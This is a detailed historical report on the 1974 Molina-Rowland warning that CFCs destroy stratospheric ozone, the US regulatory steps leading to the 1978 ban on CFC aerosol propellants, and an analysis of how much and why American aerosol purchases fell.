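# How scientists' warnings led to CFC restrictions in the 1970s, how aerosol buyers responded, and what the case shows for AI

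## What did Molina and Rowland warn of in 1974?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that industry sold for decades as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy ozone. They based this on calculations, and nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Within four years Americans had sharply cut their purchases of CFC sprays and the federal government had banned most of them. The case has become a standard example of regulation that experts led without mass public alarm, so it comes up in arguments about governing artificial intelligence (AI).

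### The ozone layer

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). According to Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, ozone makes up an average of three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere, and about 90 percent of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, in the ozone layer. Together with ordinary oxygen, ozone blocks all the sun's ultraviolet light of wavelengths shorter than about 290 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It also absorbs much of the neighbouring band, UV-B, which runs up to 320 nanometres and can damage living cells.

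Sunlight both creates and destroys ozone. Short-wave ultraviolet splits an O₂ molecule into two atoms, and each joins another O₂ to form O₃. Ozone also splits when it absorbs light, but the loose atom usually joins another O₂ at once and forms ozone again. Ozone is permanently lost only when a loose oxygen atom hits an ozone molecule and the two become ordinary oxygen. The British scientist Sydney Chapman worked out this balance in 1930. By the 1950s, better measurements suggested that the atmosphere held perhaps half the ozone that Chapman's reactions implied, so something else had to be removing it. Chemists found that the cause was catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction without being used up, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone.

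### CFCs and their uses

CFCs came into use as refrigerants in the early 1930s. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the substances they replaced had a record of being flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally. CFCs do not burn, have low toxicity and react with almost nothing at ordinary temperatures. During the Second World War, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticides worked much better as a fine mist. Once low-pressure valves and nozzles were available, CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) became the standard propellants for aerosols (products in pressurised spray cans). Their inertness suited them to products such as perfume, because the propellant should not react with the perfume during months in the can or with the skin it lands on. CFCs often appear in documents of the period as fluorocarbons, or as Freon, DuPont's brand name.

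A group of US agencies reviewed the warning a year after it appeared. Their report (Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, 1975) put world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1973 at 1.7 billion pounds (about 770,000 tonnes), excluding the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, up 11 percent from the year before. The United States produced nearly half of this. About half of American output went into spray cans and 28 percent into refrigeration and air conditioning. Most of the rest went into plastic foams and solvents.

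Americans bought about 3 billion aerosols in 1973, and 50 to 60 percent of them used CFCs as the propellant. Most household sprays used other propellants. More than 90 percent of the CFC in aerosols was in personal products, mainly hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. The biggest source of the gas was therefore one of the easiest to do without. Deodorants in other packaging had sold well for years, whereas manufacturers knew of no good replacement for most refrigerants.

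### How the gas gets to the ozone

The scientific question began with measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock. Using an extremely sensitive detector he had built for trace gases, he found CFC-11 in the air of western Ireland and then in every sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica. The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched all that industry had ever made. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, Lovelock wrote in 1973 that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard", a statement he later found to be wrong.

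Rowland, whose field was radioactive tracers, wanted to know what would eventually become of such a molecule. Molina joined his laboratory in 1973 and chose the problem from several on offer. Rowland (1995) admitted in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that neither of them had significant experience with atmospheric chemistry.

They first looked for anything that might remove CFCs from the lower atmosphere. Most substances there are removed by one of three processes. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured molecules such as chlorine gas, rain washes out soluble ones, and hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment, reacts with almost anything that has a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFC-11 and CFC-12 are transparent to visible light, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

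What remains is slow, random mixing upwards. Eventually some of the gas reaches 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the oxygen and ozone that had shielded it, and there it meets ultraviolet light of wavelengths short enough to knock off a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

Only a small fraction of the gas is that high at any moment, so the average molecule lasts for decades. Molina and Rowland initially estimated 40 to 150 years for the two gases.

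### The chlorine cycle

The loose chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Sum: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a single oxygen atom that could otherwise have formed another ozone molecule. Together they produce the same loss that Chapman had described, but far faster, and they leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again.

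The cycle stops when a chlorine atom hits a methane molecule instead of ozone and forms hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. Rowland estimated that at 30 kilometres a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. That fits the figure in Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, of about a thousand ozone molecules destroyed for each chlorine atom before it ends up as hydrogen chloride. Hydroxyl can later remove the hydrogen, and the cycle resumes. It ends for good when the hydrogen chloride sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain carries it down. Over that whole period one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, according to Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, which would mean the cycle restarts roughly a hundred times. Some accounts give "thousands" and others 100,000, possibly just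 because they count up to different points.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle before Molina and Rowland, earlier in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, but had not yet published their work. Molina and Rowland identified a large and growing source of chlorine, the CFCs used in household aerosol sprays. Rowland (1987) recalled that the work "suddenly took an ominous turn" when they connected this source to the cycle.

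### The supersonic aircraft dispute

Ozone was already a public subject. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after a long fight. The fight was mostly over cost and noise, but damage to the ozone layer came up late in it. That year the chemist Harold Johnston of Berkeley warned that the engines of these aircraft would put nitrogen oxides straight into the stratosphere. These gases destroy ozone through the same kind of cycle as chlorine, with NO and NO₂ in place of Cl and ClO. The Department of Transportation responded with a three-year research programme. It spent $21 million directly, and other agencies spent an estimated $60 million on related work, by Lubkin's account.

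More than a dozen groups had already built models of what aircraft exhaust would do to ozone, and some of them could now add chlorine to test the CFC warning. Their results agreed within a factor of about two. The models were not fully independent, since they all took their figures for how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light from Rowland and Molina, and their reaction rates from one common list. But the groups handled the sunlight and the chemistry in their own ways, and all of them still found that CFCs would deplete ozone.

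### How much ozone, and by when

In their *Nature* paper, Molina and Rowland calculated that if emissions stayed constant, the amount of CFC in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. They warned that the atmosphere probably could not absorb that much chlorine without consequences, but they did not estimate what percentage of the ozone would be lost. Few people noticed the paper until September 1974, when the American Chemical Society held a press conference at its meeting and national coverage followed. Molina and Rowland had brought five copies of a 150-page report to that meeting, and about 250 more went out within a few weeks.

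Percentage estimates of ozone loss then began to circulate, often without their assumptions. Science News' *Freon* (1974) reported that Rowland expected a 10 percent loss within 50 years if production kept growing by 9 percent a year. The magazine also attributed the tenfold to thirtyfold rise in CFCs to that growth, although the *Nature* paper had derived it from constant emissions. In the full scientific version, *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment* (1975), Rowland and Molina put the loss so far at about 1 percent and the eventual loss at up to 15 or 20 percent if emissions continued indefinitely at their present rate. In October 1975 Lubkin reported that Rowland stood by an "original prediction" of 7 to 13 percent for emissions at the 1972 rate; the federal reviewers had by then settled on about 7 percent for the same case.

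The predicted ozone loss of 7 to 13 percent is for a steady state, when as much CFC breaks up each year as is released at the ground. Some later accounts mistakenly say this loss would occur within 15 years, but because the gases last for the better part of a century, reaching a steady state takes many decades. The estimates of 7 to 13 percent and 15 to 20 percent do differ, but by about as much as one would expect given what was known of the chemistry. In the year after the warning, one new laboratory value for a reaction rate raised the predicted loss by a factor of 1.4, and two others together cut it by about half.

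### Skin cancer

The worry about losing even a few percent of the ozone was that more UV-B would reach the ground. The Federal Task Force estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would let in about 2 percent more UV-B. That would raise the number of non-melanoma skin cancers, which are common and mostly curable, by about 2 percent, with a range from 0.7 to 5. The United States had around 300,000 such cases a year, and about one in a hundred was fatal. A separate calculation, based on how rates vary with latitude, gave between 2,100 and 15,000 extra cases a year for each 1 percent loss, with a median of 6,000. Multiplying that median by seven gives about 42,000 extra cases and 400 deaths a year in the United States for a 7 percent loss. The actual numbers would probably be higher, since the effect grows faster than the loss.

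The evidence that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer was good but not conclusive. Skin cancer rates doubled with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator. People nearer the equator differ in other ways besides their exposure to ultraviolet, but in animal experiments ultraviolet light clearly caused tumours. The evidence was much weaker for melanoma, which is rarer but far more often fatal. Few people had studied the possible harm to crops, livestock and wild ecosystems, and nobody could predict the effect on climate.

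Science News wrote that a 1 percent loss of ozone could bring about 8,000 additional skin cancers "this year". The number is within the official range, but the date is wrong. The official figures are for a population that has lived with thinner ozone long enough for its cancer rate to stabilize, and the reviewers estimated a lag of decades between cause and effect.

### Theory, measurement and delay

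By the summer of 1974 scientists had measured CFCs in the lower atmosphere, and in the laboratory they had measured the light that CFCs absorb and the speed of the main reactions. But Molina and Rowland had no measurements of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air and found that the share of CFC-11 fell with height as calculated. This was strong evidence that the gas reached the stratosphere and broke up there. Other flights found that hydrogen chloride increased with height, as the theory also predicted. No one had yet directly measured either of the two substances that do the damage, chlorine atoms and ClO, in the stratosphere, and the Federal Task Force called that gap the most crucial one.

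Nobody had observed an ozone loss that they could attribute to CFCs. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had increased by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and had fallen by 1 or 2 percent since, probably for natural reasons. At middle latitudes, it varies by about 25 percent between seasons and by as much as 10 percent from day to day in winter. A man-made loss of 1 percent would be undetectable among these fluctuations.

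CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere, so Rowland and Molina pointed out that if the world waited to see an ozone loss before stopping emissions, the loss would still get worse. After all emissions stopped, ozone would keep thinning for about another decade and then need a century or more to recover. The federal reviewers estimated that ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10 percent for several years before anyone could confidently blame human activity. They expected about that much loss in total if emissions held at the 1972 rate.

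## How did the warning become a federal ban by 1978?

In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to CFC propellants in most American sprays. Scientists supplied the evidence, but others started nearly all the formal steps that led to the order. Campaigners petitioned for a ban, legislators held hearings and passed laws, and officials set up a federal review and wrote the final rule.

In the United States, different federal agencies had authority over CFCs in different products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authority over sprays containing food, drugs or cosmetics; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over pesticides; and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) over most other household products. Because the FDA's authority covered hair sprays and deodorants, it regulated about 85 percent of the products with CFC propellants, according to the CPSC.

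| Date | Step | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Petition to the CPSC for an immediate ban | Campaigners |
| December 1974 | First congressional hearings | Legislators |
| January to June 1975 | Federal task force and its report | Officials |
| June 1975 | Oregon's ban on CFC sprays | State legislators |
| September 1976 | National Academy of Sciences reports | Scientists, with government sponsorship |
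| October 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Legislators, with officials urging them on |
| October to November 1976 | Announcements of a phase-out | Officials; at the CPSC, in reply to campaigners |
| August 1977 | Ozone provision in the Clean Air Act | Legislators |
| March 1978 | Final rule | Officials |

### The petition and the task force

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that works largely through the law, made the first formal demand for a ban when it petitioned the CPSC in mid-November 1974. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the group cited Michael McElroy of Harvard, who calculated that ozone would fall by 10 percent within fifteen years and that skin cancer would rise by 20 percent. McElroy expected much faster change than Rowland and Molina did, probably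 because he assumed that CFC use would keep growing quickly. A month before the petition, a five-man panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, had called for an extensive investigation. Its chairman, the physicist Donald Hunten, went further, saying it was "obvious" that manufacture of the propellants should stop.

The law gave the CPSC 120 days to grant or deny the petition and required it to ban any product that posed an "unreasonable risk of injury". But the commission delayed its decision, citing a federal study then under way. The NRDC sued on 30 May 1975 to force a decision, and the commission denied the petition in mid-July (Schulz, 1975, *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*). It cited insufficient evidence that CFCs harm the ozone layer, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Even if the commission had agreed, it could not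 have regulated the hair sprays and deodorants that released most of the gas.

The CPSC was waiting for a study by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS). The Council on Environmental Quality and the Federal Council for Science and Technology had set up the task force in January 1975 with members from more than a dozen agencies. In June it called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". It said that unless new evidence removed that concern, the country would need to restrict CFC-11 and CFC-12 to sealed, recycled systems and to refilling existing refrigerators and air conditioners. But it asked regulators to wait until the National Academy had finished a longer study. If the Academy agreed, the task force said, regulators should start writing rules, which could take effect by January 1978.

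IMOS also explained why officials might have to act before anyone could measure the harm. An unguarded machine or contaminated food soon hurts people, and regulators can respond, but CFCs would do their damage decades later. Public concern was therefore a poor guide to the risk, and many of the people who would suffer were not the ones using the sprays. The task force shared Rowland and Molina's worry that waiting for a measurable loss would make the damage worse. It concluded that once officials had "reasonable assurance" that the effects would occur, they should treat those effects as if they were already happening. It added that officials should be very cautious about hypotheses with little support.

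Schulz, a legal commentator on the report, thought this reasoning conflicted with the advice to wait. The Academy was only reviewing existing research, as the task force had just done, so it was hard to see what the delay would add. He guessed that the advice was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act immediately and others that wanted concrete proof of harm first. That seems plausible, but the compromise still gave the government, from June 1975, a published condition for starting to regulate and a target date.

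### Congress and Oregon

A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearings on CFCs in December 1974. At further hearings in September 1975, Rowland testified that scientifically "the case for an ultimate ban is quite clear", according to Capital Chemist. Industry representatives, the head of NASA and the co-chairs of IMOS asked Congress to wait for more evidence, including the Academy's study.

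Congress itself never banned CFC sprays. In June 1975, Oregon became the first state to do so. Its legislators acted on the theory more than a year before the Academy reported and nearly three years before the federal rule, though one state's ban could make little difference to the atmosphere.

Congress's more important contribution was the Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976. Until then, no federal agency had authority over CFCs in car air conditioners, industrial refrigeration or plastic foams. IMOS had urged Congress to fill the gap, and John Quarles, a senior EPA official, had cited ozone as a specific reason to pass the law. After it passed, EPA head Russell Train named CFCs as one of two hazards his agency would tackle immediately.

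### What the Academy advised

The Academy published two reports on 13 September 1976. A panel led by the chemist Herbert Gutowsky had studied the chemistry, and its parent committee, led by the statistician John Tukey, had considered the consequences and what to do about them.

The panel calculated that if the world went on releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, ozone would eventually fall by about 7 percent, with about half of the loss coming in the first 50 years. The true figure was fairly certain to lie between 2 and 20 percent. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* attributed a fivefold range of uncertainty to seven reaction rates together, and a threefold range to the use of models with only one dimension, height. The panel warned that even the 2 to 20 percent range made no allowance for reactions that nobody had yet recognised as important. During the study,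 Rowland, Molina and a colleague had already found that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily locks up chlorine, was more stable than expected, and including it cut the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.85.

In 1976 the Academy predicted an ozone loss of about 7 percent, and *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (Kaufman, 1977) gives the same figure. Some later accounts wrongly say that the Academy predicted 15 to 18 percent that year. The higher number probably comes from its next assessment, in 1979, which put the eventual loss at 16.5 percent, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). News reports at the time erred in the other direction. Time, for example, wrote that CFCs could deplete the layer "by as much as 7%", which turned the best estimate into a maximum.

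Tukey's committee then estimated the effect of a delay by comparing a halving of CFC releases in 1977 with a halving in 1979. The magazine Resources reported that the later start would change the ozone loss at any future date by no more than one-sixth of 1 percent. After more than a century, that might mean fewer than five extra deaths a year.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. If ozone will eventually fall by 7 percent and takes 50 years to fall half that far, it initially falls by about 0.1 percent a year. Halving emissions avoids about half of that, so waiting two years adds about 0.1 percent to the loss. The committee expected new measurements during the wait to narrow the uncertainty considerably, and the panel thought two years of vigorous work could shrink it from a tenfold range to a fourfold or fivefold one.

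So the committee recommended a short wait. It considered selective regulation "almost certain to be necessary at some time". It said the government should decide within two years, and should regulate if an ozone loss of more than a few percent still looked like a major possibility once the data had improved. Tukey stressed that two years was a maximum, while CFC producers wanted the full two years whatever the research found in the meantime. The committee also wanted labels on CFC sprays straight away.

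### Why the agencies did not wait

IMOS met on 21 September, eight days after the reports came out. Its members agreed that the Academy had confirmed their findings from the year before, and they unanimously recommended that the agencies begin writing rules. On 18 October the EPA told pesticide makers to stop using CFCs unless they could show that a product needed them. The FDA announced that it would phase CFCs out of the sprays it regulated. It had been preparing for nearly two years. In December 1974 it had asked for a lead agency to coordinate an environmental impact statement in case the government decided to regulate. The CPSC reversed its position on 24 November and granted an NRDC petition for a ban on CFCs in products such as household cleaners.

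The agencies appeared to ignore the Academy mostly because they counted its two years differently. Train (1976), in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, told the meeting on 3 December that the EPA could finish its rules within the Academy's two years only "by starting now". Before it can issue a rule, an agency has to publish a proposal, take comments, hold hearings and answer objections, and the agencies let this run alongside the research. The Academy's two years ended in September 1978, and the first deadline in the final rule fell on 15 October 1978.

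The FDA made this point in its rule, which survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024). It said it could still postpone or withdraw the ban if new evidence justified doing so. Its more basic objection to waiting was that the best available estimates showed that CFCs reduced ozone, it considered the consequences unacceptable, and nobody could say when scientists would settle the remaining questions. The Academy's calculation does not really resolve this last problem. If waiting two more years would have done almost no harm in 1976, it would also have done almost no harm in 1978, and the same argument could have been made for every later delay.

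The FDA received about seventy submissions on its proposal. Of the general ones, 27 supported it and seven opposed it. The American Medical Association commended the government's efforts. The American Chemical Society objected that no one had ever based a regulation on an "unverified scientific projection", and called this "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA agreed that it should not respond to every prediction of ozone loss, but replied that in this case scientists in government, universities and industry had all examined the models, and measurements had confirmed several parts of them. The law did not require it to wait for actual injuries.

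Opponents also raised scientific objections. One argued that the ozone layer would repair itself, because any loss high in the stratosphere would let more ultraviolet light through to make new ozone lower down. The FDA answered that the models already included this effect and that it would replace only part of the loss. A manufacturer pointed out that one satellite had recorded about four times as much ozone in the upper stratosphere as the models predicted. The discrepancy was real, but according to the FDA, so little of the total ozone is at that height that it hardly affected the predicted loss.

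While the agencies were working on the rule, the predicted ozone loss grew. Scientists at a NASA workshop in 1977 estimated an eventual loss of 10.8 to 16.5 percent if releases continued at the 1975 rate. The estimate rose mainly because a new laboratory measurement showed that one reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds went much faster than chemists had thought, which meant chlorine was more destructive. The FDA took this as a further reason to go ahead. It could equally have been a reason for caution, since one measurement had changed the answer so much. In an update that December, the Academy advised treating the models' numbers with reasonable caution and declined to guess how many more upheavals were to come. By this stage, however, chemists disagreed mostly about the size of the loss, and even the Academy's lower estimate had been enough for the agencies to act.

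### What the law required

In 1975, the courts might not have accepted a ban based on predictions. Schulz pointed to a ruling that January in which appeal judges threw out EPA limits on lead in petrol. The EPA had studies that made future harm plausible, but the judges wanted "proof by events recorded and observed". A ban on CFC sprays would have failed that test. The full appeals court reversed the lead ruling in March 1976, which improved the agencies' chances of defending a ban in court.

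Congress then changed the wording of the law. The Clean Air Act amendments, which President Carter signed on 7 August 1977, gave the EPA power to protect the ozone layer from substances that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public health or welfare". According to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), Congress adopted the same standard for several other kinds of air pollution, including emissions from fuel additives, the subject of the lead case. The old text on fuel additives covered emissions that "will endanger" health. Under the new wording, the EPA needed good grounds to expect harm but did not have to show that harm had occurred or was certain.

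The aerosol ban did not depend on this amendment. The agencies had formally proposed the ban in May 1977, three months before Carter signed the amendment, which left their existing powers in place. The EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, whose test was whether a product posed an "unreasonable" risk. The FDA acted under its food and drug law and used the same term to justify its own rule. The amendment is evidence that Congress approved of regulating on a well-supported prediction, but it does little to explain why the agencies did so.

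### Non-essential uses

Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what people would lose by avoiding it, which was a reason to start with deodorants and hair sprays. Home refrigerators mattered for health and, according to Resources, accounted for less than 1 percent of worldwide CFC releases, while antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products accounted for more than half. The alternatives to CFC sprays had drawbacks. Hydrocarbon propellants are cheap but highly flammable, compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and hand pumps produce a less fine and even spray. The FDA considered these inconveniences small compared with the risk.

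The final rule of 17 March 1978 kept the three deadlines from the proposal:

- From 15 October 1978, companies could no longer make CFCs for use in most aerosols.
- From 15 December 1978, they could no longer fill such products with CFC propellants.
- From 15 April 1979, they could no longer ship them between states.

Shops could sell their remaining stock. The agencies had already begun requiring warning labels, partly to encourage people to stop buying CFC sprays before the ban took effect.

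They exempted products that they judged to need CFCs, such as asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides and sprays for aircraft maintenance. Between the proposal and the final rule, the FDA added an inhaled form of ergotamine, a migraine drug, to the list and removed sprays for preserving cell samples in cancer tests. The rule covered CFCs only as propellants, so manufacturers could still put them in spray cans as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

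The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning or foams, and it applied only in the United States. Train had estimated that ending non-essential sprays would reduce American demand for CFCs from 737 million pounds a year to about 345 million. Because the country made about 40 percent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12, that reduction amounted to roughly a fifth of the world total. In October 1976 he had asked the other NATO countries to commit to a similar phase-out.

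### The expected costs

When the agencies proposed the ban, the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for the first four years. Consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million a year, because products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. Americans were buying 2.4 billion aerosols a year, and the ban would affect between a third and a half of them, or 800 million to 1.2 billion cans. Saving 8 to 19 cents on each can would total $64 million to $228 million a year, close to the estimate.

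These were forecasts, and the savings assumed that people would be content with the cheaper products. The two figures also overlap, since some of the money consumers would save was money the industry would lose. Still, they suggest a much smaller disruption than DuPont had warned of in 1974, when its spokesman cited an $8 billion industry with 200,000 workers, though DuPont's total included refrigeration and other uses that the agencies had decided to leave for later.

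EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that many manufacturers had already switched to other propellants or pumps before the first deadline, and that CFC releases from American aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

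## How far did Americans stop buying aerosol sprays, and why?

Between 1973 and 1977, before the federal ban took effect, the amount of CFC gas released from American sprays fell by about 40 percent. Shoppers bought fewer spray cans, but there was also a recession, some manufacturers changed the gas in their cans, and part of the fall came after the agencies had announced that they would phase out CFC sprays. Popular accounts often give a larger number and credit all of it to shoppers who heard the ozone warning and stopped buying.

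### What the figures measure

The numbers in circulation differ partly because they measure different things.

| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs released from American sprays | 1973 to 1977 | Down about 40 percent, from 511 million to about 300 million pounds |
| American production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for all uses | 1974 to 1975 | Down about 20 percent |
| World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for all uses | 1974 to 1975 | Down about 15 percent |
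| Spray cans sold in the United States, with any propellant | 1973 to about 1977 | Down about 20 percent, from 3 billion to 2.4 billion |
| "Sales" of or "demand" for sprays, in later accounts | Early 1970s to 1977 or 1978 | Down 50 to 66 percent |

The 40 percent figure comes from CFC manufacturers, who reported that their sales for propellant use had fallen by that much over three years. Two FDA scientists, Hoffmann and Klauder, cited the report in *Fluorocarbons* (1978), the agency's environmental impact statement for the ban. They applied the drop to an estimate for 1973 to get the figure for 1977. The EPA later published both numbers as official statistics, but nobody had measured the 1977 figure directly. The calculation also started from 1973, although three years before 1977 is 1974. American production of these gases was about 4 percent higher in 1974 than in 1973, so correcting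 for this would raise the 1977 figure only slightly.

Manufacturers had a reason to report a large drop, because it made a ban look less necessary, but the number of cans sold gives a rough check. Americans bought 1.5 to 1.8 billion CFC sprays in 1973, and in 1977 the agencies expected the ban to affect 800 million to 1.2 billion a year. The midpoints of these ranges give a fall of 39 percent. The ranges allow anything from 20 to 56 percent, and the manufacturers' figure is near the middle of that span. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, also describes a large fall in demand, which left American CFC producers with more capacity than they could use.

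CFC releases from American sprays fell by about 210 million pounds before the ban began, a drop equal to about 12 percent of the 1973 world total. Hoffmann and Klauder put that total, which includes related gases, at about 1,730 million pounds.

The world figures are harder to interpret. Resources reported that world use of CFCs fell by about 15 percent from 1974 to 1975 because of bad publicity, with all of the decrease in the United States. Since the country accounted for about half of world use, American use would have had to fall by 30 percent, which is probably too high. Hoffmann and Klauder give the same 15 percent for world production, but they say only that the decline was "primarily" American and that American production fell by about 20 percent. A 20 percent fall in half of the market accounts for only 10 of the 15 percentage points, so production in the rest of the world would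 have had to fall by about 10 percent.

*Resources* added, probably before anyone had complete figures for the year, that world use continued to decrease in 1976. But producers' data compiled in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) show that world production of CFC-11 rose that year. It fell from 815 million pounds in 1974 to 692 million in 1975, rose to 749 million in 1976, and fell again to 707 million in 1977.

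Production figures also include CFCs for refrigeration, foams and solvents. In 1973 sprays took about 59 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that American companies made. If the 20 percent fall in production in 1975 was the same for every use, sprays used 20 percent less, but if it was all in sprays, they used about 34 percent less. The true figure is probably between the two. Gill's *Lessons from Montréal* cites a June 1975 New York Times report that a lack of demand had forced some producers to cut CFC output by 40 percent.

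The number of cans fell by less than the amount of CFC, because nearly half of all sprays had never contained it. Cans fell 20 percent, from 3 billion to 2.4 billion a year, or from about 14 for each American to about 11. Both totals are rounded and come from different documents, so the drop could easily be a few percentage points larger or smaller. The industry's own annual survey of cans filled would be a better source. *Aerosol Products Industry Growing Steadily, Survey Reveals*, from the trade association CSPA, says that businesses have relied on this survey for more than half a century, but its counts for the 1970s are hard to find.

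### The claim that demand fell by two thirds

Many later accounts give much larger numbers. The Attic's *How the World Saved the Planet* (2025), a popular retelling, says without giving a source that sales of aerosol sprays had dropped by 50 percent by 1978. Gill writes that American demand for aerosol products had fallen by 66 percent by 1977. He takes the figure from *Ozone Diplomacy*, a 1991 book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances.

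For the whole market before the ban, the best-supported figures are about 20 percent fewer spray cans and about 40 percent less CFC in sprays. A two-thirds fall does not fit the figures from the time. It would have left Americans buying about 1 billion cans a year in 1977, but the agencies put the number at 2.4 billion. A fall of that size in CFC releases from sprays would have left them at about 170 million pounds that year, not 300 million. The two-thirds claim might be true of one product, such as hair spray, or of a later date when the ban was taking effect.

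### Shoppers and manufacturers

CFC releases from sprays could fall in three ways. People could give up a product altogether, buy it as a stick, roll-on or hand pump instead, or keep buying the spray while its maker filled the can with another gas. As the EPA pointed out in 1978, shoppers in the last case need not have decided anything and might not even have noticed the change.

The number of cans helps to separate these causes, because the total stays the same when manufacturers only change the propellant. The total fell by about 600 million, so people were buying fewer sprays. Taking the middle of each range again, the number of CFC cans fell by about 650 million, and the number of other cans hardly changed. This suggests that shoppers accounted for most of the fall in CFC cans. But manufacturers could still have played a large role. The totals would be the same if worried shoppers had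 also given up 300 million cans that never contained CFCs, and manufacturers had switched 300 million others from CFCs to hydrocarbons.

Most of the reduction must have come from personal products. According to Hoffmann and Klauder, hair products, deodorants and antiperspirants released 75 percent of the CFC propellant in 1973, and other personal products such as colognes and shaving lathers released another 8 percent. Household products such as cleaners and waxes released only 6 percent, and pesticides, coatings and food sprays about 10 percent. If every maker of a non-personal product had dropped CFCs, the total would have fallen by about 16 percent. Even then, CFC release from personal products would have had to fall by nearly 30 percent for the total to fall by 40 percent. Wax and polish companies made some of the best-known announcements about giving up CFCs, but their products can explain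 only a small part of the reduction.

Deodorant buyers could switch easily because sticks and roll-ons were already on the same shelf. We don't know how many people switched and how many went without. We have found no survey from 1974 to 1977 that asked Americans whether they had changed what they bought, though one may exist. Sales figures show how much less people bought, but we have to infer the reasons from indirect evidence, including the opinions of officials at the time.

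Hoffmann and Klauder thought two things had "likely" caused the drop in CFC sprays: public concern about health and the environment, and an intensive advertising programme in 1977, which the industry had started, to promote other ways of dispensing the same products. They did not try to estimate how much each contributed. By 1977, though, the agencies had announced the phase-out, and companies had good reason to move their customers to pumps and sticks before the deadlines. Some people who bought pump sprays that year may therefore have been responding to advertisements that companies ran only because a ban was coming.

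The timing of the fall gives a rough idea of how much was voluntary. If CFC use in sprays fell by 20 to 34 percent in 1975, it fell by about 100 to 175 million pounds that year, out of a total reduction of about 210 million pounds by 1977. So if the 1975 drop lasted, roughly half to four fifths of the reduction came before any federal agency had announced a phase-out. But the federal task force had said in June 1975 that restrictions would probably be necessary, so even that year's fall was not entirely free of government pressure.

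The rest of the decline came in 1976 and 1977, probably mostly in 1977. *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), a table from the United Nations climate secretariat (UNFCCC), puts sales of CFC-12 for propellants at 237,000 tonnes in 1976 and 186,000 tonnes in 1977, a fall of 22 percent. The table covers more than the United States, and some of the change may also be due to bookkeeping, because reported sales for refrigeration rose by 22 percent in the same year. Still, if manufacturers were preparing for the American ban, one would expect a sharp fall in 1977.

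### The recession and the price of propellants

The American economy was in recession from late 1973 until the spring of 1975, and people might have bought less hair spray whatever they thought about ozone. Production outside the United States also fell by about 10 percent, although people in most other countries had heard much less about the danger, which suggests that the recession mattered. If it also reduced American production by 10 percent, only about half of the American fall in 1975 could be due to the ozone warning.

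The recession probably explains less than this, for two reasons. First, American production of CFCs and related gases still grew in 1974, from 1,056 million to 1,102 million pounds, although the economy shrank all year. Growth had slowed from nearly 13 percent the year before, but production fell only after the warning had become national news. Second, CFC sprays did not recover when the recession ended. By 1977 Americans had been spending more freely for two years, yet manufacturers were selling 40 percent less CFC for sprays than before. The recession might explain part of a dip in 1975, but not a loss that was still there two years later.

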